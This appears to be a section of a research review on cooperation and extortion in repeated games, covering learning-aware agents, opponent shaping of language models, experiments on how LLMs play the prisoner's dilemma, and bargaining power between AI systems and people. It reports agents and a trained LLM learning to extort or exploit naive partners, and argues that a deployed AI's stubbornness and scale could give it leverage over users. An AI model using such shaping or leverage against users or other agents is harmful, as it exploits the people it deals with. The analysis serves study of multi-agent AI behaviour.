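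Two extortioners can end up cooperating, even though such a pair earns only the payoff for mutual defection, because each rewards the other for cooperating. In Meulemans and colleagues' set-up, a learning-aware agent keeps its strategy fixed over a whole series of games, which is long enough to observe a naive partner learning. Two learning-aware agents therefore can't observe each other learning. Each faces a partner that keeps demanding a large share, and each earns more by giving in, so they end up cooperating.

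Hilbe and colleagues had already described much the same process in populations in their 2013 work on adaptive dynamics, where the extortioners' baseline payoff rises while their slope stays the same. When the baseline of an extortioner with χ = 3 reaches the payoff for mutual cooperation, the extortioner becomes a generous player with the same χ.

A population of learning-aware agents alone could not escape mutual defection. If Alice's partners don't change while she watches, she cannot find out that rewarding cooperation would bring more of it. Adding naive learners lets her discover this. Meulemans and colleagues calculated that with naive learners present, only one change to its probabilities benefits an agent that always defects. It gains by cooperating more often after it has exploited a cooperator, and so begins to repay cooperation. In simulations that started from almost constant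 defection, agents quickly learned to shape naive partners and later began to cooperate fully with each other.

Tit for tat isn't an equilibrium in this mixed population either. Agents that started with it moved to a slightly different strategy that shaped naive learners faster, while still cooperating fully with each other.

The same pattern appeared in neural networks that had to learn from experience. Each network played 20 games of 10 rounds with its partner, and naive learners made up three quarters of its partners in training. The network was given no information about which kind of partner it was facing. The trained networks cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, getting them to cooperate in the early games and exploiting that cooperation towards the end. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the networks failed to cooperate.

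In another game, two players gather apples from an orchard that produces less as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river helps both players but takes time away from gathering. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, and when they played each other, they divided it more evenly.

This only partly supports premise 4. Learning-aware agents treat each other fairly, but they learn to do so in a population where most of their interactions are unequal. The naive learners provide the pressure that moves the other agents out of mutual defection, and they receive the smallest share of the gains.

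### Cooperation without separate naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues used different kinds of agent for the naive and learning-aware roles in their experiments. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that one agent can play both roles. Their agents are small neural networks that remember the whole game so far. Training changes a network's weights slowly, over many games. The weights stay the same within a game, but the network can still adapt to its partner's earlier moves, which is called in-context learning. It can therefore be a fast, naive learner within a game and a slow, learning-aware one across training.

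Each game lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly drawn probabilities, including one for the opening move. Agents had no information about who their partner was beyond the moves in the game.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict how a game will continue, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs. With both methods, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

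To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and to move towards the best reply within the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its habit of adapting to whatever seemed to pay.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort in this way and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other during a game, and training then reinforced the change until they cooperated.
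4. They trained agents on the full mixture of partners, which combines all these pressures. Early in training, agents opened games against each other by attempting extortion, and cooperation rose as the game went on.

The second and third stages had more mixed results than the summary suggests. The extortioner trained by predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its partner but less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 by playing in an irregular pattern that Weis and colleagues call a complex adversarial strategy. Pairs of A2C extortioners trained together moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection.

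The game also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues used this to approximate an endless game and consider it long enough for networks this small. A more capable agent might learn to count rounds and defect near the end, as some of the "nice" programs in Axelrod's first tournament appear to have done.

### What happens when agents can recognise each other

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. When they removed the fixed strategies and trained agents only against other learners, the agents ended up defecting. This fits the explanation, because such agents have no reason to learn to adapt within a game, and a partner that doesn't adapt can't be shaped.

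The agents also ended up defecting when they still played against the full mixture of partners but were told at the start of each game who they were facing. If the partner played a fixed strategy, the agent received that strategy's exact probabilities. A blank signal meant that the partner was another learner.

The two failures probably have the same cause. Cooperation in the mixed population was a side effect of agents not knowing who their partner was. An agent that knows its partner's probabilities doesn't have to work them out during the game, and it can play one way against fixed strategies and another against learners. What it learns from one group then no longer affects how it treats the other, so against learners it is in much the same position as an agent that has never met a fixed strategy.

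This could matter for AI systems, which may be able to identify each other by name, developer or style. An agent trained in a varied population might learn to cooperate with other learners only because it can't tell them apart from simpler programs. If it can recognize other learners from the first round, the pressure to cooperate with them may disappear.

But this result doesn't show that recognition destroys cooperation in general. The blank signal showed an agent what kind of partner it had, but not how that partner would respond. LOLA and M-FOS agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though they could see each other's whole strategies. Meulemans and colleagues' networks had to infer what kind of partner they faced, and by the end of training they treated naive and learning-aware partners quite differently but still cooperated with each other. Weis and colleagues' agents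 also had the labels throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents learned to cooperate before they could recognise each other.

### Training language models to shape their partners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied shaping to language models with ShapeLLM, a method based on M-FOS. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. They played in sets of five 20-round games. The naive model updated after each game, and the shaper updated only after each set. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

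The payoffs differ from those of the donation game, with mutual defection paying 1 point:

| Game | Two naive models | Shaper and naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a higher payoff to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 and 2.86 |

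In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time while its partner almost always cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally let it fall further. The result was nearly the same whether the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a model the extra information about past outcomes didn't produce this result without the shaping method.

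This goes well beyond extortion. The partner could have earned at least 0.9 points a round more by always defecting, a simple strategy it had failed to find. As with M-FOS and the naive learner, the exploitation depended on the partner learning badly. The model was also very small by current standards and could not reason in writing before it moved. A stronger model might notice that it was being exploited, but it might also be better at shaping.

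The other two games show that shaping can help both sides. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets less than one who hunts hares. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hares, while pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stags. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The same method produced exploitation or cooperation depending on the shaper's payoffs.

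These experiments pair a shaper with a naive model, so they support the claim that learning-aware agents exploit naive ones. They don't test whether two language models trained to shape each other would move from extortion to cooperation. Weis and colleagues place Piche and colleagues' *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) in the other branch of this research. In that branch, an agent works out the effect of its play from an explicit model of its partner's learning step, as LOLA does.

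### Unequal speed, foresight and payoffs

The route from extortion to cooperation works for agents that are much alike. Researchers only partly know whether it also works for agents that differ, because they have tested differences in foresight far more than differences in speed or payoffs.

A naive learner is open to extortion because it updates many times while its partner's strategy stays fixed. But Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. both trained their learning-aware agents at equal speeds, so they didn't test what happens when one such agent learns faster than another.

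The baselines and slopes suggest that relative learning speed could matter a great deal. If two extortioners' baselines rise together, their slopes stay positive, and each keeps rewarding the other for cooperating. If Bob learns faster, his baseline gets ahead of Alice's, and he can then raise his payoff further by lowering his slope, which means punishing her less. If his slope falls so far that he cooperates unconditionally, she has no reason to stop extorting him. A fast learner could therefore concede so much that its slower partner never has to concede anything, as in the Red King effect.

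Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it earned 0.83 points a round, less than the 0.96 that an ordinary LOLA agent earned against another. They took this as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit, but warned that a broader search for strategies could still find a way to exploit it.

M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, earning 1.27 points to LOLA's −0.09. When it was trained by reinforcement learning, it only drew level, at 0.97 to 0.98. Lu and colleagues thus showed that an agent with more foresight can exploit one with less, though not every training method produces an agent that does.

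Agents can also earn less when both look further ahead. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the partner's learning steps a LOLA agent anticipated. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but pairs that looked 20 steps ahead earned little because each agent tried to extort the other.

They attribute this to how LOLA predicts the partner's learning, starting from the partner's current strategy. After a few simulated steps, the predicted partner is still close to the real one, which extorts, so giving in looks worthwhile. After 20 steps, the predicted partner has learned to comply, so extortion looks better. Cooperation improved when Meulemans and colleagues made the agents give some weight to the partner's current strategy.

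Unequal payoffs are the least explored of the three. Both experiments that trace cooperation back to extortion used a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both players. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed one player's payoffs, but that player was the shaper and its partner was naive.

Symmetric payoffs also make the outcome look fairer than the mechanism guarantees. Full cooperation in these games splits the payoff evenly, so agents that push each other towards efficiency arrive at fairness without aiming for it. In Chicken, the drivers get the highest combined payoff whether both swerve or only one does, and each prefers to be the one who goes straight. The two LOLA agents therefore had no single efficient outcome to push each other towards, and both went straight and crashed.

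## Language models as players

The learning agents discussed so far trained on the games they played. A general-purpose language model brings habits to the repeated prisoner's dilemma that it picked up from human writing and from later training as a helpful assistant. Its weights stay fixed during play, but it can still adapt within a game because its prompt contains the earlier rounds. For premise 4, that learning agents end up with nice, forgiving strategies, it matters whether these habits are already nice and forgiving, and whether they last once users start copying the highest-scoring agents.

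Researchers can ask a model for one move at a time, ask it to write a whole strategy in advance, or make written strategies compete and see which survive. These methods sometimes give different results. Most of the models in these experiments are small or inexpensive, and models stronger than any of them now exist.

### Thirty rounds against the extortion programs

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play against the four programs, two extortionate and two generous, that German students had faced in 2014. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model played 50 games against each program, at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the length of each game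 as exactly 30 rounds.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and how much more it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after its partner had exploited it.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | After CC minus after CD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
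| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −28 |

The students in 2014, who played 60 rounds without knowing when the game would end, cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortioners. DeepSeek's model resembled them on this measure, and Qwen's reacted more strongly. With the extortioners, the reasoning models' games clustered near mutual defection, where each side earned about 1 point a round. Olmo differed from the other reasoning models in treating the two kinds of program almost alike.

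Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness, partly because the extortioners outscored the instruction-tuned models. But against a fixed extortioner, full cooperation earns a higher score than steady defection, even though the extortioner scores higher still. Compliance would be a real weakness against a partner that could raise its demands.

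Qwen's written reasoning suggests that the reasoning models defect simply because they consider each round in isolation, although their defections look like refusal. In one example, Qwen let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate. Cooperating was then worth 3p points and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the present move affects the partner's next one. The same omission makes a no-regret learner defect against an extortioner.

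Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt for Qwen and Llama, reminding the models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Llama barely changed, but the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Qwen must therefore have cooperated in at least 80% of rounds with the generous programs and at most 20% with the extortionate ones.

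Qwen's cooperation with the extortioners collapsed early in the game, with or without the reminder. If the reminder had made Qwen good at maximising its total score, this cooperation should have risen too. Simple reciprocity could explain the collapse, because the extortionate programs defect first and never cooperate after mutual defection. As with people, we can't tell from the moves alone whether Qwen defected because the split was unequal.

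In a separate test, five copies of a model played ten-round games with one another. Jung and colleagues instructed two of the five to cooperate persistently. The other three then cooperated about 9 points more if they were reasoning models but 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned, so adding cooperative agents to a group doesn't reliably make the rest more cooperative.

### Strategies written in advance

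A model that miscalculates a single move might still be able to describe a good strategy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe complete strategies in words, and a model then turned the descriptions into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

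Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game openly. Another disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The 75 strategies from each model and prompt then played one another for 1,000 rounds at the usual payoffs.

Since the prompts asked for aggression, the experiment can't show how often a model would choose it unasked. It does show what the models think cooperation and aggression consist of, and how well each pays. These are the average payoffs per round under the open description:

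| Model | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.893 | 1.890 | 2.982 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.244 | 1.239 | 3.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.400 | 2.397 | 2.998 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.079 | 1.074 | 3.000 |

The cooperative strategies scored only 0.003 to 0.005 points a round less than their aggressive opponents, or 3 to 5 points over the whole game. Tit for tat can fall behind by at most 5 points. Other mixtures of strategies could produce the same averages, but the models seem to have written something very close to tit for tat, perhaps only because their training data described it.

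Asking a model to criticise its own work changed the aggressive strategies most. Claude's then earned 2.82 points a round against cooperative strategies, up from 1.89. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a warning that self-critique can make aggression more effective. However, the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive. The gap between their cooperation rate and that of the cooperative strategies fell from 56 percentage points to 16. They earned 2.43 points a round against each other, up from 1.00, so a population of them would do fairly well.

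### Which written strategies survive

Zúñiga Bolívar then put the three attitudes into populations of 12 players, in which high scorers tend to replace low scorers until only one attitude remains. An attitude with no advantage should win in a share of runs about equal to its starting share of the population, which serves as the benchmark. The table shows the range of results across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs each.

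| Starting players (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Accidental moves | Runs ending all aggressive | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

With equal starting numbers and no accidents, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve settings. Neutral strategies won most often in the other two, in one case by four runs out of 500. The order of these two attitudes means little, because under the open description neutral strategies almost always cooperated with cooperative ones. The two are therefore close to neutral mutants, with little selective advantage over each other, and chance largely decides which wins. The firmer result is that aggressive strategies won less often than chance would predict in all twelve settings.

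Accidental moves made an aggressive ending more likely in every setting. The accident rate was high, with each player having a 10% chance of making a mistake, so about one round in five contained at least one. In most settings, though, aggressive strategies ended up near or below the benchmark for luck, which suggests that mistakes mainly removed the reciprocal strategies' advantage. This fits tit for tat's known weakness when players make mistakes.

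An aggressive majority did the most damage when accidents also occurred. In every setting without accidents, aggressive strategies won less often than their two-thirds starting share would predict. With accidents, they exceeded that share in two settings for Gemini 2.5 Flash (77% and 73%) and in one for Gemini 3.1 Pro (70%), though the 70% is within sampling error of two-thirds.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation. The prompt matters at least as much as either. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended in aggression in 2% of balanced, accident-free runs when the prompt described the game openly and in 24% when it disguised the game. With the open description, the four models ranged only from 2% to 14%. Each provider's own model also turned the strategies into code, so the differences between providers may partly reflect coding ability.

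Some independent evidence supports a difference between providers. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played alongside classic strategies, choosing move by move. The models made almost 32,000 decisions. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Google's models were again aggressive and OpenAI's were cooperative.

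The chance that a round would be the last was 10% or 25% in most of these tournaments and 75% in one. At the usual payoffs, tit for tat can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability δ is 0.9 or 0.75, as it was in most of the tournaments. When δ is 0.25, even grim trigger can't sustain cooperation, so a model that defects is responding sensibly to a short game.

### Larger groups and persistent defectors

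All of these strategies played in pairs, where a player can punish only the partner who defected, but in a group, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone. This difference probably helps explain why *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis et al., 2026) reports a much bleaker result with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Their agents played three group games: contributing to a public good, avoiding a shared disaster and using a common resource. Simulated users copied set-ups that had earned other users more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and payoffs were low in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that newer models led to worse outcomes in this work, and leaves open how this fits with the cooperative results for pairs.

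The simulated users cared only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar product or find switching too much trouble, which would slow the spread of selfish agents.

A few agents that always defect can also lower cooperation among agents that still meet in pairs. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 104 agents play five-round games. After the researchers introduced constant defectors, overall cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7.

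The study usually had five defectors. They alone would lower the average cooperation rate by less than 5 percentage points, so the other GPT-5.5 agents must have reduced their cooperation from about 95% to about 87%. Tit for tat would explain only about 4 points of that 8-point drop, because only one partner in twenty was a defector. The agents probably also became warier of cooperative partners.

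### Fair shares regardless of the stakes

A model can also look cooperative because it has a fixed habit of dividing things equally. To separate habit from strategy, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the incentives in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120, then with probability p everyone loses whatever they have kept.

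If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Players who care only about their average payoff therefore gain from reaching the target only when p is above one half.

Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero. At a risk of p = 0.1, they kept at most about 20 units, while paying nothing would have left them with 36 on average. Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share. People responded to the risk much more in an earlier experiment with the same rules, where half of their games succeeded at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

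Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even at p = 0, when there was nothing to prevent. Strong dislike of risk can't explain this, though it could explain paying at p = 0.1. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan paid more, Claude, Gemini and Luna could mostly work it out, and their answers changed correctly with the risk, but their payments hardly changed.

Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered sharply reduced payments at zero risk, to an average of 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. At p = 0.1 both still paid about 20. Under this instruction, only Luna responded to the size of the risk, paying about 8 units at p = 0.1 and 20 at p = 0.9.

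These models seem to default to an equal split, whether or not it is efficient. Premise 4 describes a different kind of fairness, in which agents come to split equally because they have learned from dealing with each other that it benefits them.

The default also made groups fragile. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target but never exceeded it. When Qwen, which usually paid nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Generous players fared badly because a partner could leave most of the paying to them. In a group with five copies of Grok, Luna paid only 10.5 units and the Grok copies covered the rest.

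Which model spreads depends on the models users compare it with. In a simulated population of six agents, all in one group, copying the highest earner favoured Qwen, which tended to pay less than the others. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this rule, compared with 76% when the simulation picked models at random. In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, Gemini, which paid its fair share, took over at moderate and high risk.

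Extortion loses its advantage in larger populations for a similar reason: outscoring one's immediate partners is no longer enough. This result doesn't contradict the selfish outcomes that Willis and colleagues found, because they enlarged the groups rather than the population.

### How much the wording matters

We would learn little about a model's character from these experiments if a trivial change to the prompt reversed the result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of a model. They told each copy to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit, and varied whether these instructions appeared as prose, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied how the prompt described the game and presented past rounds.

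The table gives the largest change in cooperation from each variation, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game | 19 | 3 | 9* | 9 |
| Format of past rounds | 6 | 3* | 14* | 1* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose description, 23% with the list, and 97% with the table of instructions, which used almost the same phrases as the list. No theory of repeated games accounts for how instructions are formatted, so a cooperation rate from a single prompt is weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere.

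High cooperation between copies is also poor evidence of how a model treats a weaker partner. An earlier paper by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports GPT-5.2's results against a program that always cooperates. The model earned 2.00 more points a round with the table layout than with the prose description. Against such a program, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model always cooperated with the prose description and always defected with the table.

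The model with the table must have defected against the program from the first round, although it usually cooperated with its copy in that round. It had no history to react to in either case, so some difference between the two prompts may explain part of what Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' interaction.

The scale of the payoffs also affects how much language models cooperate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged. Across 10,000 ten-round games, cooperation rates varied with the multiplier by 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3-235B, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20, which ranged from 27% to 91%.

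Another result suggests that the models sometimes misunderstood the game. Its payoffs were penalties, which players should keep low. When none was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. If a model mistakes the penalties for rewards, cooperating always seems to give the higher payoff, so a selfish player would cooperate. Han and colleagues don't establish the cause, but their Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this mistake by telling models to maximise a reward.

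They also compared each game with four textbook strategies, including tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. Most games matched none exactly, and about 95% of those they labelled tit for tat were only approximate matches. The models' play may be much less strictly reciprocal than their descriptions of reciprocity suggest.

Given these audits, the SODE results are the most open to doubt, because they come from one basic prompt, and adding a single sentence to it changed Qwen's behaviour substantially. The finding that aggressive written strategies do poorly is better supported, since it held for four models under three quite different prompts. The fair-share habit survived two rewordings in every model except Grok, while Qwen's last-round failures appeared under some phrasings and not others.

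## Bargaining power: who concedes, among AI systems and between AI and people

Premise 5 is that repeated dealings lead to fairness even when the parties are unequal. Extortion benefits a player who holds to an unequal split if the other player adjusts, so each would like to be the one who holds out. If both hold out, they get the payoffs of mutual defection. Which player gives in depends on things the standard game leaves out, such as what each loses while the dispute lasts.

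### Extort or comply

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a strategy before a very long game starts. They can extort with χ = 3, comply by always cooperating, or play tit for tat. These are their average payoffs per round, with Alice's first:

| | Bob extorts | Bob complies | Bob plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice extorts** | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice complies** | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
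| **Alice plays tit for tat** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without tit for tat, this is a game of Chicken. Alice does best to extort if Bob complies and to comply if Bob extorts, and the same is true for Bob. There are therefore two unequal equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which they extort.

In another equilibrium, both players choose at random between extorting and complying. If Bob extorts with probability x, Alice expects x + (41/11)(1 − x) from extorting and (21/11)x + 3(1 − x) from complying. These are equal at x = 4/9. Each player then averages 83/33, or about 2.52 points, which is less than the 3 each would get if both complied. In about one match in five, both extort and get 1 point each.

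Tit for tat adds a fair equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points each, and either would drop to 1 by switching to extortion. In a population, extortion pays only if enough players have stopped retaliating. If a share y complies unconditionally and the rest play tit for tat, a rare extortioner comes out ahead when

(41/11)y + (1 − y) > 3, or y > 22/30.

That is about 73%, while a steady defector needs only 50%. But the fair equilibrium is weaker than these figures make it look, because complying never earns less than tit for tat in the table and earns more against an extortioner. As soon as Bob suspects that Alice might extort him, he has a reason to comply instead of playing tit for tat.

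Partners who always defect, whom the table omits, give him a reason to keep insisting. Tit for tat earns 1 point a round against them, and complying earns 0. If a share d of possible partners always defect and a share e extort, tit for tat does better than complying when d is above (10/11)e. So willingness to retaliate is useful mainly as protection against partners who always defect.

Bob can also comply safely only if something keeps Alice from switching to steady defection once he does.

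### Who gives in first

In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how a patient player can profit from a reputation for stubbornness. Suppose Alice plays a series of matches, each against a new partner who can extort or comply. Every partner sees how she played before, cares only about his own match, and thinks there is a small chance, say 1%, that she always extorts.

A partner complies if he thinks the chance that Alice will extort him is more than 4/9, so one who holds out must have put it at 4/9 or less. If she then extorts him, the next partner's estimate of the chance that she is committed to extortion is at least 9/4 times the previous estimate. Starting from 1%, five such matches raise the estimate to at least about 58%, which is above 4/9, so at most five partners hold out. If Alice is patient enough to disregard the early losses, she averages close to 3.73 points,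 even if she could have changed her strategy at any time.

This result requires that Alice's partners can see her record and won't meet her again. If they can't see it, each starts from 1%. If Bob expects to keep dealing with Alice, he may refuse in order to build a reputation of his own.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed that contest in 2000 as a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out until one gives in. Their approach fits this game if Alice extorts with χ = 3, Bob plays tit for tat, and each has a 1% chance of being truly unable to give in. Until one of them gives in, they get 1 point each. If Bob gives in, he gets 1.91 and Alice gets 3.73. If Alice gives in, they get 3 each.

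1. Bob loses 0.91 points by waiting another round, and if Alice gives in, he gains 1.09 points in every later round. He is just willing to wait if her chance of giving in each round is 0.91/1.09, or 0.83, times his discount rate. The discount rate is how quickly later payoffs lose value for a player, roughly 1 − δ.
2. Alice loses 2 points by waiting and would gain only 0.73 points in every later round. She is just willing to wait if Bob's chance of giving in each round is 2.75 times her discount rate.
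3. The longer a player holds out, the likelier it seems that the player can't give in. This reputation grows at the rate at which the player was expected to give in. With equal discount rates, Bob's grows 3.3 times as fast as Alice's.
4. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, because nobody keeps waiting for a partner who will never give in. Alice has to make up for her slower start by giving in immediately with a probability of 96%.

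So between equally patient players, the fair demand is much the stronger one. For Alice to win, Bob's discount rate must be more than 3.3 times hers. At these payoffs, the required ratio for any extortion factor is 3 divided by the points per round that Bob gains by giving in:

| Alice's χ | Alice and Bob, if he gives in | How many times Alice's discount rate Bob's must be |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | About 3 and 3 | 1.5 |
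| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.13 and 1.31 | 9.6 |

Alice will find it hard to win a greedy demand because it leaves Bob little to lose by holding out. She can also win by being more credible, meaning more likely to be unable to give in. If the players are equally patient and Bob's chance of being unable to give in is 1%, hers must be above 25% for her to win.

Abreu and David Pearce extended this reasoning in 2007 to repeated games in which players choose how to treat each other while they bargain. They assumed that players can sign binding agreements about all later rounds, and that each has a small chance of being one of many stubborn types. As that chance shrinks, the outcome approaches a division John Nash proposed in 1953, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other during a dispute and how much it loses by doing so. In the standard prisoner's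 dilemma, both players should ask for 3 points and defect until they get it.

The folk theorem allows a huge range of splits, so this is a strong argument for fairness between equals. It also suggests that unequal parties will reach unequal terms, even if both are patient and neither makes a mistake. Without binding agreements, a party that gives in has no guarantee that doing so will end the dispute.

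### Between AI systems and people

The side that adapts more slowly has the advantage, as in the Red King effect, provided that it is also stubborn, as Hilbe and colleagues put it. A deployed language model can meet both conditions, because its weights usually stay the same between releases while its users keep adjusting to it. A program whose terms nobody can change is also far more credible than a person, because it almost certainly can't give in.

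In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students who knew they faced a computer increasingly gave in to extortion over 500 rounds. The advantage would shift to people if a company kept retraining its system on whatever users rewarded, because the system would then be the one adapting. But a system that anticipates how people learn can adapt quickly without conceding.

The party that loses less by waiting has the advantage. That will often be the AI system, which can work for longer than a person and pursue many negotiations at once. But an agent buying something its owner needs tomorrow is bound by that deadline. The evidence is theoretical, and in the war-of-attrition calculation a small difference in patience isn't enough to impose even a slightly unfair split on someone who insists on fairness.

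Running many copies of one model puts its owner in the position of Fudenberg and Levine's patient player. Millions of people deal with the same system, each has little at stake, and few have reason to take a loss by refusing on everyone's behalf. The owner could use this position to build a reputation for fair terms as easily as for harsh ones. People can offset this advantage by acting together, through a regulator or a large customer, because a collective negotiator also has many future dealings to protect.

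Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents built on one model as "low variance", meaning they tend to act alike in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. A person who finds an argument that makes one agent concede can expect it to work on many others built on the same model.

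The option to leave favours the side with better alternatives. Suppose Alice can earn points elsewhere during her dispute with Bob, while he still gets only 1 point a round. If they are equally patient and he insists on tit for tat, she can win a 3-to-1 split once her alternative is worth more than about 2.4 points a round. In the experiment by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, people who could replace a partner were much more likely to become extortioners.

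People have a bargaining advantage over AI systems as long as they can switch to a competing product or do without one. An employer who can give a worker's tasks to an AI system has the same advantage over the worker. The AI system makes the threat of replacement credible, and the employer collects the gains.

A game that ends when one side no longer needs the other is a more serious problem, because the threat that sustains cooperation disappears. Under grim trigger, a player who defects loses 2 points in every later round that would have brought mutual cooperation. If Alice expects to need Bob for N more rounds, a defection that gains her G points once brings no net benefit as long as G is at most 2N. In the standard game G is 2, so one more round is enough to cancel the gain. If a single defection gained her 200 points, she would have to expect to need him for another 100 rounds.

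If Alice and Bob both know when she will stop needing him, cooperation can unravel backwards from that date, as it does from a known last round. Bob may start defecting long before then, which hurts them both. He does better by securing binding terms while she still depends on him.

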